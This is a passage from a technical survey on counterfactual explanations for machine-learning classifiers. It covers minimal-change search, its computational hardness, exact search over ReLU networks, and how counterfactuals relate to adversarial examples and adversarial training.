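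### No unnecessary features, or the fewest

When size means the number of changed features, the "smallest" change can be one that involves the fewest features of any change that works, or one that would stop working if any feature were left out. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have a steady income ($x_1$) and either savings ($x_2$) or a guarantor ($x_3$), and one approved applicant has all three. Losing the income would lead to a refusal. So would losing both the savings and the guarantor, but losing only one of those two would not. The set {2, 3} therefore contains no unnecessary feature, but {1} is smaller.

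A program can find a set of features with none unnecessary by checking each feature once. It starts with every feature free to change. It then fixes each feature in turn at its original value and checks whether some change to the remaining free features would still alter the decision. If so, the feature stays fixed. Otherwise, it becomes free again. One pass is enough because fixing more features never creates new ways to alter the decision.

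The result depends on the order, though. Starting with $x_1$ leads to {2, 3}, because losing the savings and the guarantor is enough without changing the income. Starting with $x_3$ and then $x_2$ leads to {1}. To be sure of finding the shortest set, the program may have to check many combinations. Each answer must also be certain, so the program needs a solver that can prove that no suitable change exists.

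### How hard is the shortest change to find?

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also make it possible to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time. It would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

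Artelt and colleagues collected the known results, nearly all of which assume yes-or-no features. Finding the shortest change is tractable for a linear classifier or a single decision tree. It is NP-hard for ensembles of trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers and ReLU networks, whose neurons output the larger of zero and their input.

Artelt and colleagues proved that finding a nearly optimal change is also hard in the worst case. They studied models with yes-or-no features, using the objective of Wachter and colleagues, which adds prediction loss and distance. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of $2^{p(n)}$ of the best value, where $n$ is the size of the model and $p$ is any polynomial. Even with $p(n) = n$, this factor is about a million when $n$ is 20. The theorem covers ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, forests that average the outputs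 of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour models.

A factor this large comes from the prediction loss, not the number of changed features, which can't exceed 20 in a model with 20 features. The proof translates a logic puzzle into a model, so that finding an input with the requested output means solving the puzzle. A bank often has an easier task, because it can start from an approved applicant in its records, as NICE does, and then only needs to find how small the change can be.

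Minimizing the size of a change can also be hard. Artelt and colleagues cite a 2018 theorem that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of roughly $\ln n$ of the smallest L1 change for a ReLU network with $n$ neurons. These theorems are about worst cases, and a search may do much better on the networks people actually train. Artelt and colleagues also acknowledge that the problem's complexity for continuous features remains largely unexplored.

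Some models allow much stronger guarantees. A model is monotone if raising a feature can only ever push the decision in one direction. The loan model from the first section is monotone once debt counts as a negative number. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, give an algorithm for monotone models that needs no access to the weights. It only submits inputs and reads the decisions. With high probability it finds every set of features that gives a shortest counterfactual, and the number of queries is at most

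$$S^{O(\Delta)} \cdot \log d.$$

$d$ is the number of features, and $\Delta$ is the fewest that must change. The sensitivity $S$ is the largest number of features that can each flip the decision on their own at any one input. The $O$ stands for a constant factor in the exponent, so the formula shows how fast the number of queries grows but doesn't give an exact count. Trying every combination instead takes about 167 million queries when three of 1,000 features must change.

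The algorithm saves queries by exploring a decision tree that makes the same decisions as the model, without building the whole tree. A tree checks one feature at a time, so changing a single feature can alter the decision only if the tree checks that feature on the input's path. Any further change must involve a feature checked on the changed input's path. The algorithm therefore explores only the paths it can reach with at most $\Delta$ such changes.

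A search that changes one feature at a time can't match this. If only one of 1,000 features matters, testing them individually can take 1,000 queries. Switching half of them at once, and then repeatedly halving the group that contains the answer, takes about ten. Blanc and colleagues also proved, without assuming P ≠ NP, that no algorithm limited to queries can do much better than theirs. The main limitation is that their algorithm requires the model to be monotone, and most neural networks aren't.

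### Searching every region of a ReLU network

The one-feature network at the start of this section has only two linear pieces. To the right of −1, its score is $0.2x - 1$, which reaches zero at 5. To the left, its score is $-1.2x - 2.4$, which reaches zero at −2. Comparing the distances to these two points proves that 2 is the smallest change.

Villani, Albini and colleagues, in *PICE*, do the same with many features. Each neuron in a ReLU network is either on or off for a given input. Inputs with the same on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, and inside that region the network is exactly linear. The method has three steps:

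1. Find every on/off pattern that some input can produce, and the region that belongs to it.
2. Cut each region wherever two classes have equal scores, so that each piece has a single label.
3. In every piece with a different label from the original input's, find the point nearest to that input by L2, and keep the nearest of them all.

The pieces cover the whole input space, so the result is provably the nearest counterfactual. The drawback is that there can be a huge number of patterns. Villani and colleagues tested networks with three layers of seven neurons, which have about two million on/off patterns. Most of these are impossible, and the program discards many at a time. For example, if no input can produce a certain pattern in the first three neurons, the program skips every longer pattern that begins with it. The work can still grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the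 method doesn't contradict the hardness results.

Once we know the true minimum, we can see how far other searches were from it. The table gives average L2 distances on census data and on loans from the company Lending Club, counting only the attempts that changed the decision.

| Method | Census | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| PICE | 0.064 | 0.015 |
| Carlini-Wagner, an adversarial attack | 0.335 | 0.021 |
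| Wachter and colleagues | 0.687 | 0.087 |

The method of Wachter and colleagues made changes about eleven times as large as necessary on the census data and six times as large on the loans. The attack came closer to the minimum but failed for 12 percent of the census inputs and 18 percent of the loan inputs. PICE took 64 seconds on the census data and 42 on the loans, while the method of Wachter and colleagues took less than a third of a second. A variant of PICE that searches only regions containing real data matched the full method's average distances in about half a second, but it cannot prove that no nearer point exists elsewhere.

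Even a point proved to be the nearest one that changes the network's decision may be a poor explanation. On the loan data, the nearest point changed 64 features on average. It also lies exactly on the decision boundary, so a tiny error can reverse the new decision. When Villani and colleagues sampled points close to each counterfactual on the census data, only about half kept the new decision. Moving the counterfactual a little past the boundary raised this to 98.8 percent. The distances in the table also treat categories as continuous numbers, so the nearest point can lie between two occupations.

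A sparse variant holds most features fixed and searches only over a chosen few. Either the user chooses these features or a program picks the ones that seem most important to the network. On the loan data, this reduced the average number of changed features from 64 to 3, but the average distance rose from 0.015 to 2.13. For 13 percent of the applicants, no change to the chosen features altered the decision. Another method, COGS, changed 3.4 features on average, at a distance of 0.39, and altered the decision for every applicant. The sparse variant finds the nearest point for the features it may change, but those can be the wrong features.

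### Changes that guarantee a decision

Researchers in formal explanation use exact solvers to prove statements about sets of features. A contrastive explanation is a set of features, none unnecessary, that can alter the decision if their values change. For the approved applicant, the contrastive explanations are {1} and {2, 3}. An abductive explanation is a set of features, also with none unnecessary, whose current values are enough to keep the decision whatever happens to the others. The applicant's abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}, a steady income with either savings or a guarantor.

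An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. For example, {1, 2} shares income with {1} and savings with {2, 3}. If {1, 2} shared no feature with one of them, the decision could change while the features that guarantee it stayed fixed, which is a contradiction. The same holds in reverse, so {2, 3} shares a feature with both {1, 2} and {1, 3}. This relation is called hitting-set duality, and it lets a program that has listed all the explanations of one type work out all those of the other.

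A contrastive explanation guarantees only that at least one changed input gets a different decision. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) extends the guarantee to a whole set of inputs. Suppose a refused applicant has savings and a guarantor but no steady income, (0, 1, 1). With a steady income, the input becomes (1, 1, 1), which the bank approves. The program then checks which of the unchanged features this approval depends on. It can let the guarantor feature vary, because income and savings are enough, but after that it can't let savings vary too. A steady income will therefore get the applicant the loan as long as the savings remain, with or without a guarantor. Ignatiev and colleagues call this a conjunctive counterfactual explanation, which lists the features to change, their new values and the features that must stay as they are.

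They tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets, using tree ensembles and small ReLU networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. For the networks, it changed a median of one feature and an average of 2.1, and took 0.3 seconds on average. A version of Wachter and colleagues' method changed 20 features on average, though it aimed for a predicted probability of 1, which required going well past the decision boundary. DiCE, a popular method that removes unneeded changes at the end of its search, also changed 2.1 features on average.

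Ignatiev and colleagues prove that their sets of features contain nothing unnecessary, but not that they are the smallest possible. DiCE changed fewer features in about 20 percent of the neural network cases, so smaller sets existed in those cases. On one dataset, DiCE changed an average of 4.2 features, compared with 6.1 for Ignatiev and colleagues' method.

The guarantee was also narrower for networks than for trees. In the tree ensembles, 58 percent of features could take any value without affecting the new decision. In the networks, only 22 percent could, even after the program moved each changed input away from the boundary. In 12 percent of the network cases, the guarantee covered just one input. On average, a change of two features relied on 19 others staying fixed, so the full conditions of the guarantee are harder to read than the change itself.

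For the tree ensembles, Ignatiev and colleagues also tried to list every change that altered the fewest features, counting different ranges of values separately. The program reached its five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases. In the rest, the median number of such changes was 19, and the highest was 17,697. An applicant who sees "the shortest counterfactual" may therefore be seeing one of many equally short ones.

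*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that no method can always give a counterfactual that lists only new feature values and guarantees a different decision whatever the remaining features are. This is one of the conflicts Amgoud and Cooper find among nine properties that people might want from a counterfactual method. For the refused applicant, a steady income is not enough if the savings and guarantor both disappear, and no other change would help. Conjunctive counterfactuals avoid the conflict by also naming features that must stay the same.

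The same work identifies five types of counterfactual. Some list present input values whose loss would change the decision, and others list new values that would change it. The types also differ in whether they explain one decision or a whole class, and in how much they guarantee. All the distance-based methods that Amgoud and Cooper review, including that of Wachter and colleagues, produce the type with the weakest guarantee. A counterfactual of this type always exists, but it guarantees a different decision only for the one changed input.

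### How few features do typical decisions need?

The exact minimum number of changes is much easier to find if each feature may take only one new value. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) use this restriction in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* to define the Sparse Explanation Value, the fewest features that must switch to a reference case's values to change the decision. The reference case could be the average member of the other class. A companion measure starts from the reference case and inserts the original case's values until the decision flips.

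In the first section's loan model, the refused applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 10. If the reference is the approved applicant, with an income of 50 and a debt of 5, switching only the income raises the score from −3 to 1, so the value is 1. If the reference had an income of 40 instead, that switch would raise the score only to −1, and the debt would have to change too. The value would then be 2, even though an income of 45 would have been enough by itself, because the value is the minimum only among changes that copy the reference.

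To find the smallest change, a program tries switching each feature alone, then every pair, and so on until the decision flips. Twenty features have about a million combinations, but the search usually ends early. On German credit data with 20 features, flipping a small neural network's decision took an average of 1.6 switches, and the averages for three other kinds of model were between 1.3 and 1.7. Switching from the reference's values towards the applicant's took an average of only 1.04 switches for the network. On a set of home-equity credit applications, the average was about 4.

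These numbers depend on which features may change and on how the model was trained. Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict reoffending and excluded sex and age from its explanations. For 34 percent of the people predicted to reoffend, no combination of changes to the remaining features altered the prediction, and the others needed 3.2 changes on average. Adding a penalty on long explanations during training reduced these figures to 3 percent and 1.3 changes, but accuracy fell from 68 to 65 percent.

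DiCE found that another model trained on the same data would change its prediction for one man to "won't reoffend" if his juvenile crimes rose from one to five. Sun and colleagues call this nonsensical and prefer their own explanation, which lowers his prior offences from two to one. DiCE's answer is absurd as advice, but it is true of the model, and someone checking the model for faults would want to know about it.

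Copying a reference doesn't ensure realism either. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) describes an explanation that extends a 21-year-old's credit history from three years to fifteen. The change is valid, faithful and sparse, but it would require the person to have had credit since the age of six. A program could search for the shortest change that passes a plausibility test, but the test can make the search much harder. According to Artelt and colleagues, finding the shortest change for a linear classifier is tractable without such a test and NP-hard when the test is a ReLU network.

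## When is a small change an explanation, and when an adversarial example?

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They found them with almost the same search that Wachter and colleagues later used for explanations. Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they wanted the smallest change $r$ that makes the network output $l$, with every pixel staying between 0 (black) and 1 (white). An exact solution is hard to compute, so they minimised

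$$c\,\lVert r \rVert + \mathrm{loss}(x + r,\, l)$$

and searched for a value of $c$ at which the changed image gets the label $l$. At a fixed $\lambda$, the counterfactual objective is $\lambda$ times a prediction loss, plus a distance. Dividing it by $\lambda$ doesn't move its minimum, and the result is the loss plus $1/\lambda$ times the distance. With $c = 1/\lambda$, the two objectives have the same form. They differ only in which loss and which distance they use.

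The search succeeded on every network and every image that Szegedy and colleagues tried. It made AlexNet, an early network for photographs, label a varied set of pictures "ostrich" with an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, yet 51 percent of them still got the right label. The direction of a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that random sampling rarely finds.

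### When the two searches return the same point

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, worked out how far apart the two kinds of solution can be. They assume that the score is linear near the input, $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, and that both methods measure distance by L2. Let $s$ be the target score and $m = s - f(x)$ the shortfall. If $\lambda$ now multiplies the distance instead of the loss, the method of Wachter and colleagues makes the change

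$$\delta_{\mathrm{CF}} = \frac{m}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w.$$

DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest point of the decision boundary, makes the change $-f(x)\,w / \lVert w \rVert_2^2$. The Carlini-Wagner attack makes the change $c\,w$, where $c$ is a setting of the attack. All of these are multiples of $w$, so they change the features in the same proportions and differ only in length. If the target score is 0 and $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the counterfactual becomes DeepFool's attack. The Carlini-Wagner attack matches them when $c = m / \lVert w \rVert_2^2$. (Pawelczyk and colleagues give a specific non-zero $\lambda$ for exact agreement, but it results from an algebraic slip.)

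In the loan model, the refused applicant is 3 short of approval and $\lVert w \rVert_2^2$ is 0.14. The explanation and the attack are the same change: £4,290 more income, £6,430 less debt and 2.1 more years at the same address. With an unscaled L1 distance, the counterfactual would be to pay off the whole £10,000 debt and change nothing else. The equivalence therefore leaves out the L1 distance, which is the part of the counterfactual method that keeps explanations short.

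For other settings, Pawelczyk and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the counterfactual and the Carlini-Wagner example:

$$\lVert x_{\mathrm{CF}} - x_{\mathrm{CW}} \rVert_p \le \left\lVert \frac{m}{\lambda}\left( I - \frac{w w^\top}{\lambda + \lVert w \rVert_2^2} \right) - c I \right\rVert_p \lVert w \rVert_p,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The bound can be very loose. In the loan model with $\lambda = 0.01$ and $c = 21.4$, the two points are 0.53 apart by L2, while the bound allows 104. The matrix norm takes in directions at right angles to $w$, and neither method ever moves in those directions.

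Pawelczyk and colleagues checked the bounds on census, criminal justice and credit data, and no measured distance exceeded them. They show the distances only as plots, but they also print rank correlations, which say how far two methods agree on which features to change most. A value of 1 means the same ranking. These are the averages for neural networks:

| Attack | Wachter method, justice data | Wachter method, census data | C-CHVAE, justice data | C-CHVAE, census data |
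|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Natural adversarial examples | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

C-CHVAE is a counterfactual method and "natural adversarial examples" is an attack, but both search through the outputs of a generator trained on realistic data. Their near-perfect agreement is unsurprising, because the experimenters gave both the same generator and the two objectives are identical when every feature may change. Still, the table shows that how a method searches predicts its result better than whether it was called an explanation or an attack.

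### Features that mean something

Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples rely on the same mathematics, yet the former inform people while the latter baffle them. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call this the "explanatory divide". Wachter and colleagues had offered two reasons for it: attacks use unsuitable distances, and adversarial images are not possible states of the world. Browne and Swift doubt the second reason, since some adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed.

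Their own answer is that the changed features must mean something to the person reading the explanation. Income and debt do, so a counterfactual about them is informative. So is even one that names race as the deciding factor in a hiring decision, although it gives people grounds to reject the decision. The redness of one pixel means nothing to anyone, so it can't explain why a photograph got the label "building".

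On this view, explaining an image classifier would require features that the network computes internally. Browne and Swift imagine an explanation in which an image labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if the activation of a neuron that responds to hubcaps had been 0.87 instead of 0.32. They admit the example is contrived. Some neurons have a clear meaning, such as one that responds to many kinds of sports ball, but another responds to cats, foxes and cars.

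Sparsity alone doesn't make a change meaningful. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) tests this at the extreme by changing only one pixel, an L0 limit of 1, to maximise the probability of a wrong class. The search starts with 400 random candidates, each a position and a colour. In every round, it combines existing candidates into 400 new ones, each of which replaces its parent if it fools the network better. The search runs for up to 100 rounds and needs only the network's output probabilities.

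On a noisy version of CIFAR-10, altering one pixel changed the label of 64 to 73 percent of the images, depending on the network. That test included images the networks already got wrong. On clean images that the networks had classified correctly, the rate was 23 to 35 percent. On larger photographs classified by AlexNet, it was 16 percent. Browne and Swift say the attack works in most cases, which is true only for the noisy images, but their argument holds even if the attack works only some of the time.

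The changes are easy to see, since the pixel's value shifted by about half of the brightness range on average. They are also the shortest possible explanations, because each alters only one pixel. For one picture of a dog, Su and colleagues found single-pixel changes that made the network assign it to each of the nine other classes. A viewer could learn from these changes that the network is fragile, but not what a dog or a ship looks like to it.

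### Confident answers from 5 percent of the pixels

An explanation made of untouched pixels is not necessarily more readable than an attack, which adds something to the image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found this in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, where they looked for small sets of original pixels that are enough for a confident classification when all the others are masked. On CIFAR-10, their program masks one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the network's confidence least. The pixels that stay unmasked longest form the explanation.

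Keeping 5 percent of a CIFAR-10 image leaves about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent for one type of network and for four people, who each classified 100 of these reduced images.

| Classifier | Full images | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on full images | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 |
| Network trained on the same kind of reduced images | – | 95.0 | 51.3 |
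| People | about 94 | 19.2 | – |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10 percent accuracy, so people did only a little better than chance on pixels from which the network classified almost as accurately as from the whole picture. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, another network needed an average of 9 percent of the image to be at least 90 percent confident. The pixels often lay outside the object, such as along the plate and the table for a pizza, or in the sky for a traffic light.

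Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, and they conclude that the selected pixels carry real statistical patterns because new networks can learn from them. That conclusion may be too strong, because the program used the network's predicted class to choose the pixels, so the choice could itself reveal the class. A random choice can't reveal the class, and networks trained on random pixels still reached 51 percent accuracy, so a few scattered pixels do carry information about it. But this comparison can't show how much of the remaining gap between random and selected pixels comes from the images and how much from the selection.

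The selected pixels were also specific to one network. When Carter and colleagues tested them on a second network with the same design and training data but a different random initialization, accuracy fell from 94.8 to 25.8 percent. A network trained to resist attacks still made confident predictions from sparse, unreadable pixels, so robustness alone does not solve the problem.

### Mistakes and the true label

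Meaning can't be the whole difference, according to Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*. Other researchers have attacked models whose features are perfectly meaningful, by changing the ones that experts consider irrelevant to the decision. There are also readable counterfactuals for images. Freiesleben instead separates the two by whether the model makes a mistake and by how close the changed input must be:

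- A counterfactual is an input with a different output that is as close to the original as any such input.
- An adversarial is an input with a different output that lies within some chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the original and that the model misclassifies.

His main argument is a thought experiment about a classifier that is always right. A search could still find the 9 that looks most like a given 3, and that 9 would be a counterfactual. But no adversarial example would exist, because the classifier would make no mistakes. Counterfactuals and adversarial examples therefore can't be the same thing.

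In his loan example, the counterfactual is that the applicant would have been approved with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. In the attack, the applicant claims to own two more pets than they do, and the model approves the loan. Nothing about the applicant has changed, so the approval is a mistake if the refusal was right.

Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to produce mistakes on images. Training photographs cover a tiny part of the space of possible images, and those from different classes lie far apart. An input just across the decision boundary is therefore probably unlike anything the network has seen, and the network's label for it is unreliable. Tables with a few features have simpler dependencies, which sparse changes often leave intact.

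The condition on distance is less important in Freiesleben's account. An attack larger than necessary still works, and may work on more models. A counterfactual larger than necessary can mislead, because it may include a change that had no effect. For example, if it also changes the applicant's gender, the applicant may wrongly conclude that gender mattered. A strict distance condition would exclude much of what researchers publish as counterfactuals, because many searches stop at a change larger than necessary. Freiesleben allows that counterfactuals close to the minimum can still be relevant explanations.

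The condition on mistakes is harder to apply to the decisions that people most want explained. Anyone can see whether a changed digit is still a 3. But the true label of a changed loan application is presumably whether the applicant would repay, and nobody can observe that for a hypothetical applicant. Browne and Swift point out that when an institution acts on a prediction, there may be no independent truth to compare it with. Freiesleben's definition does not apply in such cases, because he reserves the term "adversarial" for inputs that have a true label.

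A mistake can also be what makes an explanation useful. The network from the first section misclassifies its wolf on grass as "husky". If the change counts as small enough, the picture is an adversarial example by Freiesleben's definition, and it also clearly shows that the network relies on snow. Freiesleben accepts this overlap and expects it to matter most for people looking for bugs. The true label determines whether the model has erred, but whether a person can learn anything from the error depends on what the changed features mean.

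### Is the unreadable change the more faithful one?

S-CFE's sparse but implausible 4, which resembled an adversarial example, changed the network's output just as its readable 4 did. One could argue that the implausible 4 is the more faithful explanation, because the network does respond to those pixels, and a term that makes the result look realistic may only hide this from the viewer. Carter and colleagues similarly argue that a faithful method should show nonsensical patterns if the model relies on them.

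The best evidence for this position comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number $\phi(x)$ that one can compute from the input. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

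$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,\phi(x)\,\big] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y\,\phi(x + \delta)\Big] > 0.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of allowed perturbations. Features that meet the first condition but not the second are non-robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so a network will use non-robust features as readily as it uses ears or tails.

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network would assign it a wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled throughout, with dogs called frogs and ships called cats. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3 percent of the unaltered test images correctly.

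In a stricter version, all images of a given class got the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible content would then confidently misclassify normal images. Accuracy was still 43.7 percent, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help to classify real photographs. This would also explain why adversarial examples often transfer to other networks. In experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, 20 percent of the examples made for one digit-recognition network also fooled a smaller one.

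Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues, less pessimistically, that many non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with meaningful ones, so a perturbation can look like noise even though the feature behind it is related to something people recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the possibility that people would use these features in their own categories if they could see them, in which case an unreadable perturbation might reflect a good reason that people can't see.

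None of this shows that any particular adversarial example is a faithful explanation. The new networks learned from a whole training set of perturbations, and what holds for the set may not hold for each perturbation in it. A single flip shows only what the model does at one point, which could reflect a pattern that affects many ordinary decisions or an accident that affects none. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't exploit useful features at all.

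In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and comparing the copies' average output before and after the attack. If the output changes as it would for a real image of the new class, the perturbation has probably changed a feature of the data. If the output hardly changes, they call the example an adversarial bug, meaning that it exploits a weakness specific to the attacked network's weights.

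They also tested how stable each kind is by altering attacked images with the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes the network had seen in training. Only 4.5 percent of ordinary adversarial examples went back to their original label, compared with 86 percent of those designed not to fool the copies. Such a bug is a real property of the network, but it can hardly explain how the network classifies a dog if moving the picture slightly makes the effect disappear.

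The test is a flawed measure of faithfulness because it assumes that copies of a network learn much the same features. The pixel sets of Carter and colleagues mostly failed on a second copy, which suggests that copies can rely on quite different evidence. The test would then classify a pattern that only one network uses as a bug, even if that network uses it constantly. A more direct check is to make the same kind of change to many ordinary inputs and see whether the network responds in the same way. Altmeyer and colleagues instead compare a counterfactual with what the network has learned about the target class.

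Crawford and colleagues found that bugs account for a sizeable share of successful attacks with very small perturbations, while larger perturbations mostly change features of the data. At least for images, then, the smallest possible counterfactual, which is the closest input with a different label, may reveal the least about the network's usual behaviour.

Changing the network may work better than changing the search. Ilyas and colleagues filtered the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network uses, and ordinary training on these images produced a network that was somewhat resistant to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a stronger attack, accuracy on attacked images was 2.0 percent, compared with 61.6 percent after adversarial training. They also found that the filtered images still contained non-robust features. Adversarial training also protected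 against bugs at small perturbation sizes, so an attack on such a network has to make larger changes, which people can sometimes interpret.

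## Why do adversarially trained networks have sparser gradients?

Adversarial training minimizes only the loss on attacked examples, with no term for explanations, yet networks trained this way tend to have input gradients that concentrate on fewer pixels. The reason can be seen in a linear model, where the worst attack has a simple formula.

### The L1 norm inside the loss

Let the correct label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the model predict the sign of the score $w^\top x$. Its loss is $g(-y\,w^\top x)$, where $g$ is an increasing function, so the loss is high when the score has the wrong sign. An attacker may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$. The most damaging choice is to move every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that pushes the score away from the correct label, which is $\delta_i = -y\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$. Feature $i$ then contributes $\varepsilon|w_i|$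 to the damage, and the contributions add up to $\varepsilon$ times the L1 norm of the weights:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} g\big(-y\,w^\top (x+\delta)\big) = g\big(\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y\,w^\top x\big).$$

In the loan model, the weights 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1 have an L1 norm of 0.6, so an attacker who can change every feature by one unit can shift the score by 0.6. A model that resists such attacks needs weights with a small L1 norm. Since the gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, penalizing the L1 norm of the weights also penalizes that of the gradient.

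Other limits on the attack lead to other penalties. Under an L2 limit, the best attack is proportional to $w$ and the extra term is $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$. Under an L1 limit, the best attack changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the extra term depends only on that weight. An L-infinity limit gives an L1 penalty because L1 is the dual norm of L-infinity. The corners of the L1 ball, which favour counterfactuals that change few features, here favour models with few non-zero weights.

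Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this term for logistic regression and compared it with ordinary L1 regularisation, which adds a multiple of $\lVert w \rVert_1$ to the loss. The ordinary penalty persists throughout training, whereas the adversarial term is inside $g$ and can fade, because $g$ is nearly flat once the model classifies an example confidently even under attack. They also argue that an L1 penalty on the weights of a deep network overestimates the damage an attacker can do. On handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with a perturbation limit of 0.25 per pixel, but an L1 coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer was too large and left the network stuck at more than 5 percent error on its training data.

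### Which weights shrink

Chalasani and colleagues worked out which weights adversarial training reduces. They shift each feature so that zero lies midway between its two class averages. The strength of feature $i$ is $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, half the gap between those averages. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $a_i$, an attacker can move an average member of one class past the midpoint, so that it looks more like the other class on that feature.

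Suppose two features have strengths of 0.5 and 0.05, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. As long as the loss rises linearly with slope 1, increasing a feature's weight by one unit lowers the average loss by the feature's strength, but the attack raises it by $\varepsilon$. The average loss therefore falls by 0.4 for the strong feature and rises by 0.05 for the weak one, so the weak feature's best weight is zero. Without an attacker, using either feature would lower the loss.

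The theorem extends this to any convex increasing loss, for one training step. Let $\Delta_i$ be the average change in the weight $w_i$ at a step size of 1, and $\overline{g'}$ the average slope of the loss on attacked examples. If feature $i$ is independent of the other features within each class and $w_i$ is not zero, then

$$\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\Delta_i \;\le\; \overline{g'}\,\big(a_i\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i) - \varepsilon\big).$$

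The left side is negative when the weight moves towards zero. A weight with the correct sign therefore shrinks, on average, whenever its feature is weaker than $\varepsilon$, and it shrinks faster the weaker the feature is. A weight with the wrong sign always shrinks. A weight of exactly zero moves by $\overline{g'} a_i$. If its feature is weak, later steps push it back, so we expect it to hover near zero rather than stay at exactly zero. The theorem also covers groups of features that depend on one another, with weighted averages in place of the single values.

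This describes an average training step, not the point where training ends. Neighbouring pixels also depend on each other so strongly that a photograph hardly divides into small independent groups. Some results for linear regression do describe the end point. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) shows that training against L-infinity attacks leads to a sparse solution, and *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) relates the method to the square-root lasso, a form of regression with an L1 penalty. According to *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024), if a coefficient's true value is zero, its estimate can have a positive probability of being exactly zero in the limit of large samples. This requires $\varepsilon$ to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number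 of examples. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster, the estimates follow a normal distribution in the limit, so the probability of an exact zero is no longer positive.

Sparse weights give sparse integrated gradients. For a one-layer network, Chalasani and colleagues show that the score of feature $i$ is proportional to $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$, where $x'$ is the baseline, so a feature with zero weight gets a score of zero. They also prove that, for these models, training for stable explanations is equivalent to adversarial training. To encourage stability, they add a term to the loss equal to the largest L1 norm of the loss's integrated gradients between the input and any point within $\varepsilon$ of it. These integrated gradients sum to the change in the loss, and under the worst attack they all have the same sign, so the added term equals the increase in loss that the attack causes.

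### Compared with an L1 penalty on the weights

If an L-infinity attack is nearly an L1 penalty, penalising the weights directly could replace the attack and would take far less compute. Chalasani and colleagues tested this on three image datasets with deep networks and on two tabular datasets with logistic regression. The figures below give the rise in the Gini index of integrated gradients over ordinary training and, in brackets, the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

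| Data | Adversarial training | L1 penalty on weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 (0.8) | 0.004 (0.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothes | 0.06 (4.7) | 0.008 (3.4) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.081 (0.57) | 0.022 (1.51) |
| Mushroom records | 0.06 (2.5) | 0.06 (2.6) |
| Spam emails | 0.17 (0.9) | 0.15 (0.1) |

A map that spreads its scores evenly over a share $s$ of the pixels and gives the rest zero has a Gini index of $1 - s$. A gain of 0.081 is therefore like setting the scores of about another 8 percent of the image's pixels to zero, which is a modest change.

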